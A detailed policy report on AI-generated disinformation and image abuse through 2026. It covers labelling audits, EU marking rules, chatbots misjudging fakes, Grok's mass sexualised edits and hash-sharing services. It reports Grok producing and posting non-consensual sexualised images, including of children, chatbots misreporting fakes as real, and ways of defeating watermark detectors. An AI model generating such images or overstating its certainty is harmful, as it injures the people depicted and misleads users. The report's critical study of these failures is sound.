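Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Its report, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found improvement on every platform tested except Instagram. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, helps explain the scores. Meta marks AI-generated images with an older, simpler tag that IPTC maintains, instead of a C2PA manifest.

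| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Marks it recognised or missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Recognised Google's and OpenAI's C2PA manifests; missed Meta's tag |
| Pinterest | 67% | Recognised OpenAI's manifest and Meta's tag; missed Google's manifest |
| YouTube | About 50% | Recognised OpenAI's manifest; missed Meta's tag |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta's tag |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Recognised Meta's tag on some images; apparently didn't read C2PA manifests |

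LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised files from two of the three companies, which probably explains their identical scores. This is encouraging, because making a platform read one more format is easier than detecting an unmarked fake. IPTC recommends that generators attach both the older tag and a C2PA manifest, so a platform can label the file if it reads either one.

These audits also tested an easy case, because Indicator and The Washington Post uploaded marked files from well-known companies and did not try to hide where the files came from. Someone who wants to deceive people can remove the marks or choose a tool that never adds them, so platforms probably label a smaller share of malicious fakes. The marks can still help when people reshare a fake in good faith, if the copy they save still has its mark.

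### The EU's marking rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI generators to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The European Commission's definition of deepfakes includes fake people, objects, places and events, so it would cover an invented scene of ruins in Haifa.

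A voluntary code gives companies a recognised way to comply. The Commission released it in June, in European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). According to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), model providers that sign the code agree to:

- add both signed metadata and an invisible watermark;
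- preserve existing marks, where feasible, when their systems edit someone else's file;
- give the public a free way to check whether their system made a file;
- make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that a fact-checker doesn't have to try each company's in turn.

The last commitment would be especially useful in a fast-moving incident. A platform could submit a suspicious video once and learn within seconds which company's model had made it, and that company could then look for the account responsible.

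By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed at least one part of the code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). xAI, which makes Grok, and TikTok are not on the list. Both may comply with the law in other ways, but they would have to show regulators that their methods are adequate. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's efforts to promote trust across platforms.

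Article 50 has two gaps that matter for a case like Haifa. Its marking and labelling duties apply to the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them, so a platform that merely hosts a marked video can ignore the mark. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are also exempt from labelling deepfakes. A page that earns money from its videos might not qualify for that exemption, but European regulators would struggle to enforce the rule against an anonymous page run from the Philippines. The duty on model providers is more promising because they are far fewer and easier to find. California addressed the first gap with a law, signed in October 2025, that requires large platforms to show users any available information about whether content is AI-generated.

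Anyone with access to a public detector can keep altering a fake and testing it until the detector stops finding the watermark. Young and colleagues therefore advise companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks in each file, before they open their detectors to the public. On 12 August, ten days after the EU duty took effect, Indicator reported that it had looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six and fooled five of them.

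### Chatbots after the Bondi attack

After the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025, a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda shared an AI-generated image that appeared to show a survivor faking his injuries. Stockwell (2026) reports in *Riot Starter* that the image got more than 10 million views and fed a conspiracy theory that Israeli intelligence had staged the attack.

Grok misidentified a deepfake image of the shooting as authentic in replies to users, according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*. It also misidentified a genuine Metropolitan Police video of a protest in Britain as fake, and that claim got two million views.

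Stockwell explains that a chatbot has no training data about an unfolding event, so it searches the web, where it may find little besides viral posts. A fake that has spread widely can then look well supported. During the June 2025 war, Grok identified several AI-generated videos as real, including some of fake missile strikes on Israeli cities.

Other chatbots have also been unreliable. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three chatbots on 20 Sora videos that made false claims. They did the study, *AI Fools Itself*, for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They removed the visible logo from each video with a free tool, then asked the chatbots "is this real" and "is this AI-generated".

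| Chatbot | Failures without the Sora logo | Failures with the logo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok | 38 of 40 (95%) | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 (78%) | None |

The failures include refusals to answer, so the rates somewhat overstate how often the chatbots said a fake was real. The models have also changed since January 2026. But the difference between the columns suggests that the chatbots mostly relied on the logo. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT could not determine whether content was AI-generated, yet ChatGPT told users this in only 2.5% of the tests.

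Gemini did better when it could check for an invisible watermark. Chomnalez and Marchl gave it five images from Google's generator after removing the visible marks, and it identified all five. The sample is very small, but checking for watermarks seems better than asking a chatbot to judge a video by its appearance. It also depends on companies being able to read one another's watermarks, since Google's tool did not cover Sora.

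Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that AI-generated content or AI tools had played a role in at least 15 major crises, the last of which was Bondi. The crises occurred between July 2024 and December 2025, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. The researchers reviewed existing work, interviewed 25 experts and ran a simulated security incident (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*).

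The count covers different kinds of harm. After the murders in Southport, England, in July 2024, people shared AI-generated songs that called on listeners to "hunt down" groups they associated with the killer. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, amateur detectives used AI to sharpen the FBI's blurry photographs of a suspect, and the software changed the shape of his face. Many of those users may have been trying to help, and a platform looking only for deliberate deception could easily have missed the altered images.

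The researchers found enough crises in which AI had contributed to justify companies preparing for them. But they searched specifically for such crises, so their total can't show what share of all crises AI affects or how much worse it made them. They recommend that chatbots display a prominent warning when users ask about an unfolding event, and that governments decide in advance how severe an incident must be before they respond. They also want the Frontier Model Forum to create channels for AI companies to share warnings.

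### The 2026 Iran war and doubts about real footage

War broke out again in Iran at the end of February 2026, this time with the United States fighting alongside Israel. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Mansour, a co-chair of the Oversight Board, describes fakes showing Iranian missiles flattening Tel Aviv, captured American soldiers on parade, and skyscrapers collapsing in the United Arab Emirates. Mansour says much of this material went viral and reached hundreds of millions of viewers.

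Some of the AI-generated footage was old. HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media monitoring group, reproduced a 1 March post in which Tal Hagin, who tracks false war footage, identified a video of an explosion in an Israeli city as an AI-generated clip from June 2025. Hash matching could have caught copies of a clip more than eight months old, but GIFCT's rules exclude most fabricated war footage.

The Board issued its Haifa ruling during the war, and Meta replied on 8 May. Its reply says more about its general policy than about what it was doing to limit these fakes:

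| What the Board recommended | Meta's reply |
| --- | --- |
| A separate set of rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Finding dangerous misinformation in a crisis without waiting for outside partners | Already part of its work |
| Content Credentials that users can see; marks on output from Meta's own AI tools; better detectors | Partly implemented |
| Much more frequent "High Risk" labels; clear penalties for failing to disclose AI use | Assessing feasibility |

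Meta supported its claim about crises by describing "Pre-Reviewed Harmful Claims", a list of false claims that it prepares with experts before critical events so it can act on them at scale. Mansour considers this a partial step because Meta can't predict every crisis. The list also would not have helped with the Haifa video, because it supports the policy on physical harm, and Meta and the Board agreed that the video didn't meet that policy's threshold. More frequent labels would have made a difference, but Meta did not commit to them. A few of the Board's earlier recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years.

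The fakes also give people a reason to doubt genuine evidence. Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, someone who dislikes a real video can dismiss it as AI-generated, which researchers call the liar's dividend. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps verify suspected deepfakes, reported in March 2026 that people were dismissing authentic footage of civilian casualties as fabricated. This does serious harm in a war, because such footage may be the only evidence of a crime.

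Careless labelling could make the problem worse. Young and colleagues warn of "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. For example, someone could use an AI tool to change a small patch of sky in a real photograph of a bombed hospital. The tool would correctly record an AI edit, and a platform that reads only that record would label the whole photograph as AI-generated. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers which part of the picture changed.

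Credentials can also help show that footage is genuine if the camera signs each file as it records. But Young and colleagues found that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence proof of origin without secure hardware inside it. For now, a bystander who films an air strike will often have no credentials, so platforms shouldn't treat missing credentials as a sign that footage is fake.

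## Grok's undressed images of January 2026

At the start of 2026, people asked Grok's account on X to edit photographs of women, and sometimes of children, to show them in underwear or swimwear. The account posted the results as public replies. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, develops Grok and owns X, so the same company generated sexualised pictures of real people, published them and ran the platform where they spread. Everyone knew which company's software had made the images from the first picture, whereas it took days to confirm this for the voice in the Biden robocall. xAI could also have switched off image editing at any time.

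### Day by day

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit, traces the trend to August 2025, when xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for making adult content on Grok's website. X users then increasingly asked Grok's public account to undress people, and requests grew throughout December. X launched an image-editing feature on 29 December, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

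Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

| Date | X, xAI and Musk | Regulators and researchers |
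| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 December | Grok's account posts an "apology" for sexualised images of two young girls | |
| 29–31 December | X launches the editing feature; Musk shares the bikini picture | |
| 2 January | | French authorities open an investigation |
| 3–4 January | Musk warns users against making illegal content; X promises to act against it | |
| 5 January | | Ofcom contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January; AI Forensics publishes its first analysis |
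| 7 January | | AI Forensics and WIRED report that Grok's website produces far more explicit pictures |
| 8–9 January | X limits image generation to paying users; X and xAI reply to Ofcom | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 12 January | | Ofcom opens a formal investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14 January | X announces that Grok will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
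| 15 January | | Ofcom welcomes X's measures but continues its investigation; researchers find earlier images still online |

The apology on 28 December was probably a chatbot's reply to a user, so it isn't evidence that anyone at xAI had dealt with the problem. X warned users a week later but left the feature running. Each additional day added about 490,000 images, at the average rate for the nine-day surge. At least 200,000 of those were sexualised pictures of women, by the Times's estimate.

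Ofcom moved fast for a regulator: it gave X four days to explain itself, received a reply on time, and opened its investigation three days later (Ofcom, 2026). X introduced the paywall as the deadline arrived and announced the wider limits two days after the investigation began. The timing suggests that pressure from regulators had some effect, but it is hard to credit any one regulator. By 6 January, *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) was already describing complaints from governments around the world, and TechSpot listed India, Australia and Brazil among the countries investigating.

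### How many images

Grok's public images are unusually easy to count because one account posted them all. The main estimates of how many were sexual differ partly because the researchers counted different things.

| Estimate | Period | Images examined | What counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| The New York Times | 31 December–8 January | 525,000, all from 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
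| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million |

CCDH, a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and CCDH scaled this up to an estimated total of 3,002,712. Because the sample was so large, sampling error alone would shift that total by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it rests on 101 images in the sample. Even if CCDH judged every child's age correctly, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

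The definition of "sexualised" makes CCDH's estimate of 3 million images more uncertain than the sampling does. CCDH counted a picture as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. This definition would include Musk's own bikini picture. An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily noted that CCDH did not say how many of the images lacked the consent of the person shown. The number of abusive images was therefore presumably lower than 3 million.

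The Times counted a narrower category, sexual images of women. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and a second to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They didn't measure consent either. But AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images and found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to someone else. This suggests that most of the people shown had not asked for the edits.

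Some early estimates were far lower than CCDH's total, which works out at 190 sexualised images a minute. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported that Copyleaks, an AI detection company, had found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, the first day of the surge. Copyleaks called its figure conservative, and it covered only the images the company observed that day.

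Even by the Times's count, Grok's account posted at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures in nine days, far more than earlier collections held. MrDeepFakes hosted about 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Videos and single images aren't directly comparable, but the difference in scale explains why removing posts one at a time could not have kept up.

### What the paywall did

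From 8 or 9 January (reports differ, probably because of time zones), X let only paying subscribers generate images through Grok's public account. The paywall did not change what Grok would produce for subscribers, who could still use it to undress people in images, as Futurism pointed out.

The paywall still probably removed most of the volume. According to AI Forensics, verified users, most of whom are subscribers, accounted for 22% of image generations before the change and nearly all afterwards. If those users continued at the same rate and nobody new subscribed, output would have fallen by 78%. Conger and colleagues confirm that the number of images dropped significantly.

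Critics objected that X was selling access to a tool for abuse. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit that investigates online harm, accepts this criticism in *Grok'd* but sees one advantage in the paywall. A company can identify paying users more easily, and a banned user needs new billing details to return. This is a good argument for combining a paywall with bans, although CIR notes that payment in cryptocurrency weakens it.

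Later data strengthen the case for bans. Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 cases in their sample from February and March in which Grok produced an intimate image on request. Nine users accounted for a fifth of these cases, and 170 repeat requesters for more than half. Suspending a few hundred accounts across X could have removed a large share of the images with little effect on anyone else, though it would not have ended the abuse, since most of the 839 users in the sample made only one such request.

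### What the wider restrictions did

On 14 January, X announced two further limits. Grok would refuse to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. X also blocked users from generating images of real people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" wherever such images are illegal, according to DW. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* distinguishes the worldwide limit on edits from the local one on generation.

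The geographic block was weak because it depended on the requester's location, while Grok's replies were public. Someone in a country without a law against such images could generate a picture of a woman in Britain, and people in Britain could see it unless X also hid the post there. Users can also disguise their location. CIR found one prolific requester whose profile gave a US location although the account had connected through the Russian version of X's Android app.

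The refusal to edit photographs was a better measure because it took effect before publication and applied everywhere. AI Forensics found that around half of the images it sampled from Grok's account in late December showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January the share had fallen below 10%, apparently because of the refusal.

Most of that fall seems to have come before X announced the new limits. X may have changed Grok's filters without saying so, as AI Forensics suspects, or paying users may have wanted different pictures from those who didn't pay. Combined with the 78% estimate for the paywall, the fall in the share implies that revealing pictures on X fell by about 95%. This figure is rough because it assumes that subscribers didn't change how often they used the feature. Still, no other measure in the cases so far has cut the supply of harmful content on a platform by nearly as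 much within two weeks.

The abuse continued at a lower level. The 3% rate that Fontana and colleagues found in February and March was spread across the whole period, with one day slightly above 6%. This rate is not comparable with CCDH's 65%, because CCDH counted anyone in revealing clothing, while Fontana and colleagues counted only cases in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate picture of a real person and Grok complied. They lost access to the images in 1,436 conversations, perhaps because X or the users had deleted them, and some of those images could have been abusive.

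The kind of request may have changed as well. AI Forensics' *Flash Report* found that "bikini" was a common word in requests to Grok before the restrictions. Conger and colleagues found that after X announced its ban on bikinis, Grok mostly ignored requests for them but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. In the later sample, only about 5% of the abusive conversations involved swapping clothes for swimwear, and 54% involved some kind of sexualised outfit. The categories overlap and nobody classified the December requests the same way, so the evidence only suggests that users moved to requests the filter didn't cover.

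Many of these requests are also hard for a word filter to recognise. Users often asked for several small changes to clothing, pose or background, each of which might look harmless without the photograph. Fontana and colleagues therefore recommend checking the whole conversation and the finished image before Grok's account posts it. xAI was well placed to do this because it controlled both the generator and the account.

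CIR argued during the surge that a simple filter would still have helped. It collected about 1,600 requests from one hour on 7 January and found that more than half contained similar or repeated wording. CIR found the requests by keyword search, which would overstate how similar they were. But a crude filter on 1 January could have stopped many requests while xAI built something better, and users who had to invent new wording would have produced fewer pictures.

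### Grok's website and app

The January restrictions applied to Grok on X but not to its standalone app or website. CIR reported that the website required no login and that users could pass its age check by ticking a box, without proof. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok, which included far more explicit material than the public account had posted. It reported suspected images of minors to French authorities.

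Nine Reuters reporters then asked Grok for sexualised edits of photographs, sometimes stating that the person had not consented (*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). The reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves, according to dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*. In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 17 of those 45 cases, the reporters had said the pictures would be used to humiliate the person.

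In a later round, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, while rival chatbots refused, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). With so few requests, a fall from 82% to 67% is too small to show that xAI had improved the safeguards. But the rivals' refusals show that xAI could have blocked such requests with existing methods. *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the Reuters report carried by the Irish Examiner, noted that Grok's public account was no longer producing as many of these images.

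These findings are compatible with the sharp fall on X, because xAI had restricted the output that everyone could see but left much of the underlying capability in place. The restriction probably reduced harm, since a private picture doesn't automatically appear beneath the victim's own post. But users could save a picture from the app and post it anywhere. Months later, WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's website, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

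X would still have had undressed images of people even if Grok had been completely blocked from making them. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, describes posts on X that invite people to see a neighbour or acquaintance without clothes. AlgorithmWatch was studying this wider problem when X blocked its research.

### Images already published

Stopping new output did not remove the millions of pictures Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on X, at least a week after Grok's account had posted them. If the same proportion held across CCDH's full estimate, about 6,700 such images remained. These should have been X's easiest removal decisions, since almost nobody argues for keeping such images online.

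X could also find the images much more easily than in the Swift case, because one account had posted all the originals and X had a record of every one. It could have hidden all pictures that Grok's account posted after 29 December, then restored the harmless ones as reviewers or software cleared them. This would have temporarily hidden more than a million harmless images, but they were replies from a chatbot, and users could have generated most of them again. Blocking searches, which X tried in 2024, would have done little because Grok's pictures appeared under posts that people were already reading.

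Copies on other sites were harder to reach. AI Forensics says X's risk reports list a connection to StopNCII. However, StopNCII's existing hashes could not match pictures that Grok had just generated. xAI could have hashed each harmful output and offered the hashes to other platforms. X was no longer a member of GIFCT, whose terrorism database would not have accepted the hashes anyway.

The investigations by The New York Times, AI Forensics and CIR mention no such sharing, no coordinated search by other platforms, and no action by Apple or Google, which could have removed the Grok app from their stores or threatened to. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the app reportedly still undressed people in photographs after 14 January. Some of these companies may have acted privately. There is no public measurement of how many copies spread beyond X or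 how long they stayed online.

### The argument over responsibility

Musk held users responsible for what they asked Grok to make. He said on 3 January that they would face the same consequences as people who upload illegal content. xAI's terms also make users responsible for the chatbot's output. After the restrictions, X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. According to Malwarebytes, xAI had described the generation of sexualised images of minors as an "isolated" lapse.

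This position has some merit. People chose to make these requests, and sharing intimate images without consent was already a crime in Britain. CIR found at least partial location data for most of the 20 most prolific accounts in its sample, so police would have had leads. But prosecuting a user takes months, and prosecutors could not have kept up with half a million images a day.

AI Forensics makes a stronger case for holding the provider responsible. Users could get the images with plain requests, without tricking Grok, so xAI could have foreseen the abuse. The output also depended on the limits xAI had set. EU platform law mostly assumes that users make harmful content and platforms only host it, which doesn't fit a company whose own chatbot makes and posts the images.

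xAI had also invested little in prevention. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents reportedly showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X meanwhile benefited from the attention. Nikita Bier, its head of product, announced on 6 January that the platform had just had its highest engagement ever, though he didn't mention the images.

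The people pictured had little say over the images. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who replied to a picture of herself on 5 January with "Immediately delete this" and said she had not given permission. CIR found users asking why women had posted photographs of themselves at all, even when the original was a wedding picture or a professional portrait. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, called the episode "industrial-scale abuse of women and girls". Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January.

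### The regulators by December 2026

Ofcom soon reached the limits of its powers under Britain's Online Safety Act. The Act covers services on which users share content with one another, search services and services that publish pornography. Users share content on X, so Ofcom could investigate how X had handled the images. But in a statement on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not cover a chatbot that interacts with only one user at a time, does not search the web and cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover everything the chatbot produces.

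Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's standalone service. It could consider only whether xAI had adequate age checks for pornography. Perversely, Ofcom could act over the public account, where X had already added restrictions, but not over the creation of similar images on the service that xAI had left more open. Britain's privacy regulator partly filled this gap that day by opening its own investigation into whether X and xAI had processed people's personal data lawfully and had safeguards against harmful edits. Three days later, creating or requesting such an image also became a crime in Britain.

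Ofcom used its own accounts to test Grok on X in February and March, according to plans listed by Digital Policy Alert. On 14 October it narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. The update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says X had fixed a separate fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision or a fine, but it hoped to give another update before the end of the year. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

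Ofcom can also ask a court to block a service, but only if the service is still breaking the law. X's changes in January probably made such an order harder to obtain. In *Online Safety Act*, an October letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety acknowledged that the court process isn't especially fast and suggested a new power to order a company to take temporary measures in urgent cases (Griffiths, 2026). With that power, Ofcom might have been able to make X suspend image editing on 5 January instead of asking for an explanation. The case for the power is strong when a company can stop the harm with one change, but the suspension would need a short time limit and a quick appeal, since Ofcom would be acting before it had proved anything. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks to put measures in place against the spread of illegal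 intimate images.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act* says the investigation would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". These reports look like strong evidence against X, but the Commission had not announced a decision when Vergnolle was writing on 3 December. The Commission's €120 million fine against X was for breaking transparency rules. The US government is supporting Musk's attempt to overturn that fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

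Other cases were also unresolved. French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, according to a March Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. In the United States, 35 state attorneys general asked xAI how it was preventing such images, and California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter, according to Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January over explicit deepfakes of her.

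An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs another rule before it has enforced its existing ones against X. That complaint is fair for Grok's public account on X, but AI Forensics pointed out in January that the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's own website and app. The new ban is part of the AI Act, which regulates AI systems wherever people use them, so it may give regulators their first direct way to act against the routes that xAI left open.

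## Shared hash lists for intimate images

X was already a partner of StopNCII, the hash-sharing service for intimate images of adults, when Grok's account began posting digitally undressed pictures of women. The service couldn't help X recognise the new pictures, but a woman who saved one could have hashed it, and other partners could then have caught copies on their own services.

The Revenge Porn Helpline, part of the British charity SWGfL, runs StopNCII. SWGfL developed the service with Meta and launched it in late 2021. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, runs Take It Down, the equivalent service for images of people under 18. GIFCT relies mainly on companies to find terrorist content and add its hashes. StopNCII and Take It Down rely mainly on the person in the picture to do this, which gives victims some control but leaves them with much of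 the work.

### One picture's route through StopNCII

Suppose the councillor from the earlier example finds a fake nude of herself online and saves a copy. StopNCII's *FAQ* and *How StopNCII.org Works* describe what happens next:

1. She selects the picture on StopNCII's website and confirms that she is the person shown and was over 18.
2. Software on her own device computes the hash and sends only that to StopNCII. The picture stays on the device, and she can delete it afterwards.
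3. She receives a case number and sets a password. StopNCII doesn't store her name and can't recover either of them if she loses them.
4. StopNCII sends the hash to the participating companies, and later to any company that joins.
5. Each company compares the hash with images on its service.
6. If an image matches, the company reviews it and removes it if it breaks the company's own rules on intimate images.
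7. She can check whether a company has blocked the picture, although updates may take three to five days. She can also withdraw the case, but companies that already know about the picture may keep enforcing their rules against it.

StopNCII accepts AI-generated pictures on the same terms as real ones, but its submission form, *Create Your Case*, excludes the ordinary photograph used to make a fake. That is sensible, because a hash of the councillor's official portrait could lead companies to flag the portrait wherever it appears, and the hash might not match the fake. The form also excludes audio recordings, so StopNCII can't help with a cloned voice.

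A picture must be nude, semi-nude or sexual to qualify. The form gives underwear as an example of semi-nudity but doesn't mention swimwear, so it is unclear whether many of Grok's bikini pictures would have qualified.

Take It Down also collects hashes and passes them to companies. The choice of service depends on the person's age in the picture, so a 30-year-old with an intimate photograph from when she was 16 should use Take It Down. NCMEC warns that platforms may have limited ability to remove images posted in the past. It asks people who find their picture online to also report it to its CyberTipline, which takes reports of child sexual exploitation, including AI-generated images.

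### Who takes part

In November 2025, SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* listed 17 partners. They included most of the large social platforms (Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snap, Reddit, X and Bluesky), Microsoft's Bing, and adult services such as OnlyFans, RedGIFs and Pornhub's owner, Aylo. The list did not include Bumble or Niantic, which Engadget's *Microsoft joins coalition to scrub revenge and deepfake porn from Bing* had named as partners in 2024.

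Search engines are especially useful partners because they can stop showing a picture even when the site hosting it does not use the shared hashes. Google was slow to take part. In September 2025 it was still testing the hashes and expected to start using them "over the next few months", according to The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025). By then StopNCII had been running for almost four years, and Bing had been using its hashes for about a year.

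The list included no standalone chatbot or image generator, though Meta, Microsoft and X's owner, xAI, all make AI models. A model provider could use the shared hashes to recognize intimate pictures and refuse to edit them. The provider would help more by contributing hashes of harmful pictures its model had made, but StopNCII's public form accepts submissions only from the person shown.

Meta plans to get around that restriction by sharing hashes of intimate images it has removed from its own apps. Its head of women's safety said in SWGfL's announcement that this would start soon. Victims would then not have to find and submit every picture themselves, and model providers could share hashes in the same way. SWGfL wanted to automate distributing these hashes in 2026.

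### What the counts measure

According to SWGfL, people were using StopNCII to protect four million images by November 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. The figure counts submissions, so it doesn't show how many images were removed.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 million images (November 2026) | Images that StopNCII is being used to protect | Whether anyone posted them, and whether a company blocked them |
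| More than 785,000 cases (November 2025) | Cases that StopNCII has supported | How the cases ended; one person may open several |
| More than 300,000 images removed, a rate of over 90% | The Revenge Porn Helpline's own removal work | The effect of StopNCII's hashes |

The success rate on StopNCII's home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, is the Helpline's, though it is easy to mistake for StopNCII's. The Helpline has supported victims since 2015, six years before StopNCII existed. Its rate shows that many sites will remove a picture when an experienced organisation asks, but it doesn't measure how often hash matching finds a picture.

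The growth from two million to four million images is hard to interpret. More people may have heard of StopNCII, AI tools may have created more victims, or Meta's planned contributions may have started. Many people use StopNCII because someone is threatening to post a picture. That person may never carry out the threat, so a hash that never matches anything doesn't mean the service failed.

It should be possible to collect better evidence. Users can see whether a company has blocked their picture, so at least some companies must be reporting matches back to StopNCII. The total number of matches, the share that reviewers confirmed and the time each took would show how much the companies are catching, but not whether a picture had stopped circulating. To measure that, researchers could search for volunteers' pictures, with their permission, on partner and non-partner sites before and after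 submission.

### The pictures that get through

A victim can hash an image only if she knows it exists and has a copy. STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* quotes a survivor who works with women who were drugged and raped. These women may learn only much later that someone filmed them, and some then feel they have to search the internet for images of their own abuse. Ofcom's answer is that victims would need to report an image only once through services like StopNCII, which saves much repeated reporting but doesn't help a woman who hasn't found the first image.

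Each new fake also needs its own hash. If someone made 100 different nude pictures of the councillor, she would have to find and save them all, then open five cases, because StopNCII accepts at most 20 files per case. The person making the fakes could produce another hundred in that time.

StopNCII uses perceptual hashes for photographs but MD5, an exact hash, for videos, so it will almost certainly miss a recompressed copy of a video. It suggests submitting a few screenshots along with a video, but these may match only the video's thumbnail, not the video itself. StopNCII also warns that cropping a photograph or adding a filter can prevent a match.

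Companies outside the programme don't receive the hashes, so a picture can stay online indefinitely on a site whose operators have no interest in removing it, such as a site dedicated to sexual deepfakes.

Hash lists are harder still to apply to encrypted messaging, because the company carrying a message can't see the pictures in it. StopNCII doesn't cover encrypted services. In *Participating Online Platforms*, NCMEC describes Take It Down's participants as companies that scan their "public or unencrypted platforms".

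Apps could check a picture against a hash list before encrypting it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works against child sexual abuse imagery, argues for this in *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments* and says it can protect privacy too. But the software would check pictures that their senders never meant to publish, so a wrong entry in the list or a loose matching threshold could expose or block a lawful private message. That risk is easier to accept for a list of illegal images that trained analysts have checked than for one like StopNCII's, whose images no analyst has seen.

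### Lists of child sexual abuse material

Child protection organisations can check their hashes more thoroughly because they are allowed to look at the images. According to Ofcom, the IWF is the only organisation outside law enforcement with access to the British government's Child Abuse Image Database, and has graded more than two million images from it so that companies can block them. Companies also contribute hashes. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that when Google finds new material, it may hash it and share the hash through NCMEC's database.

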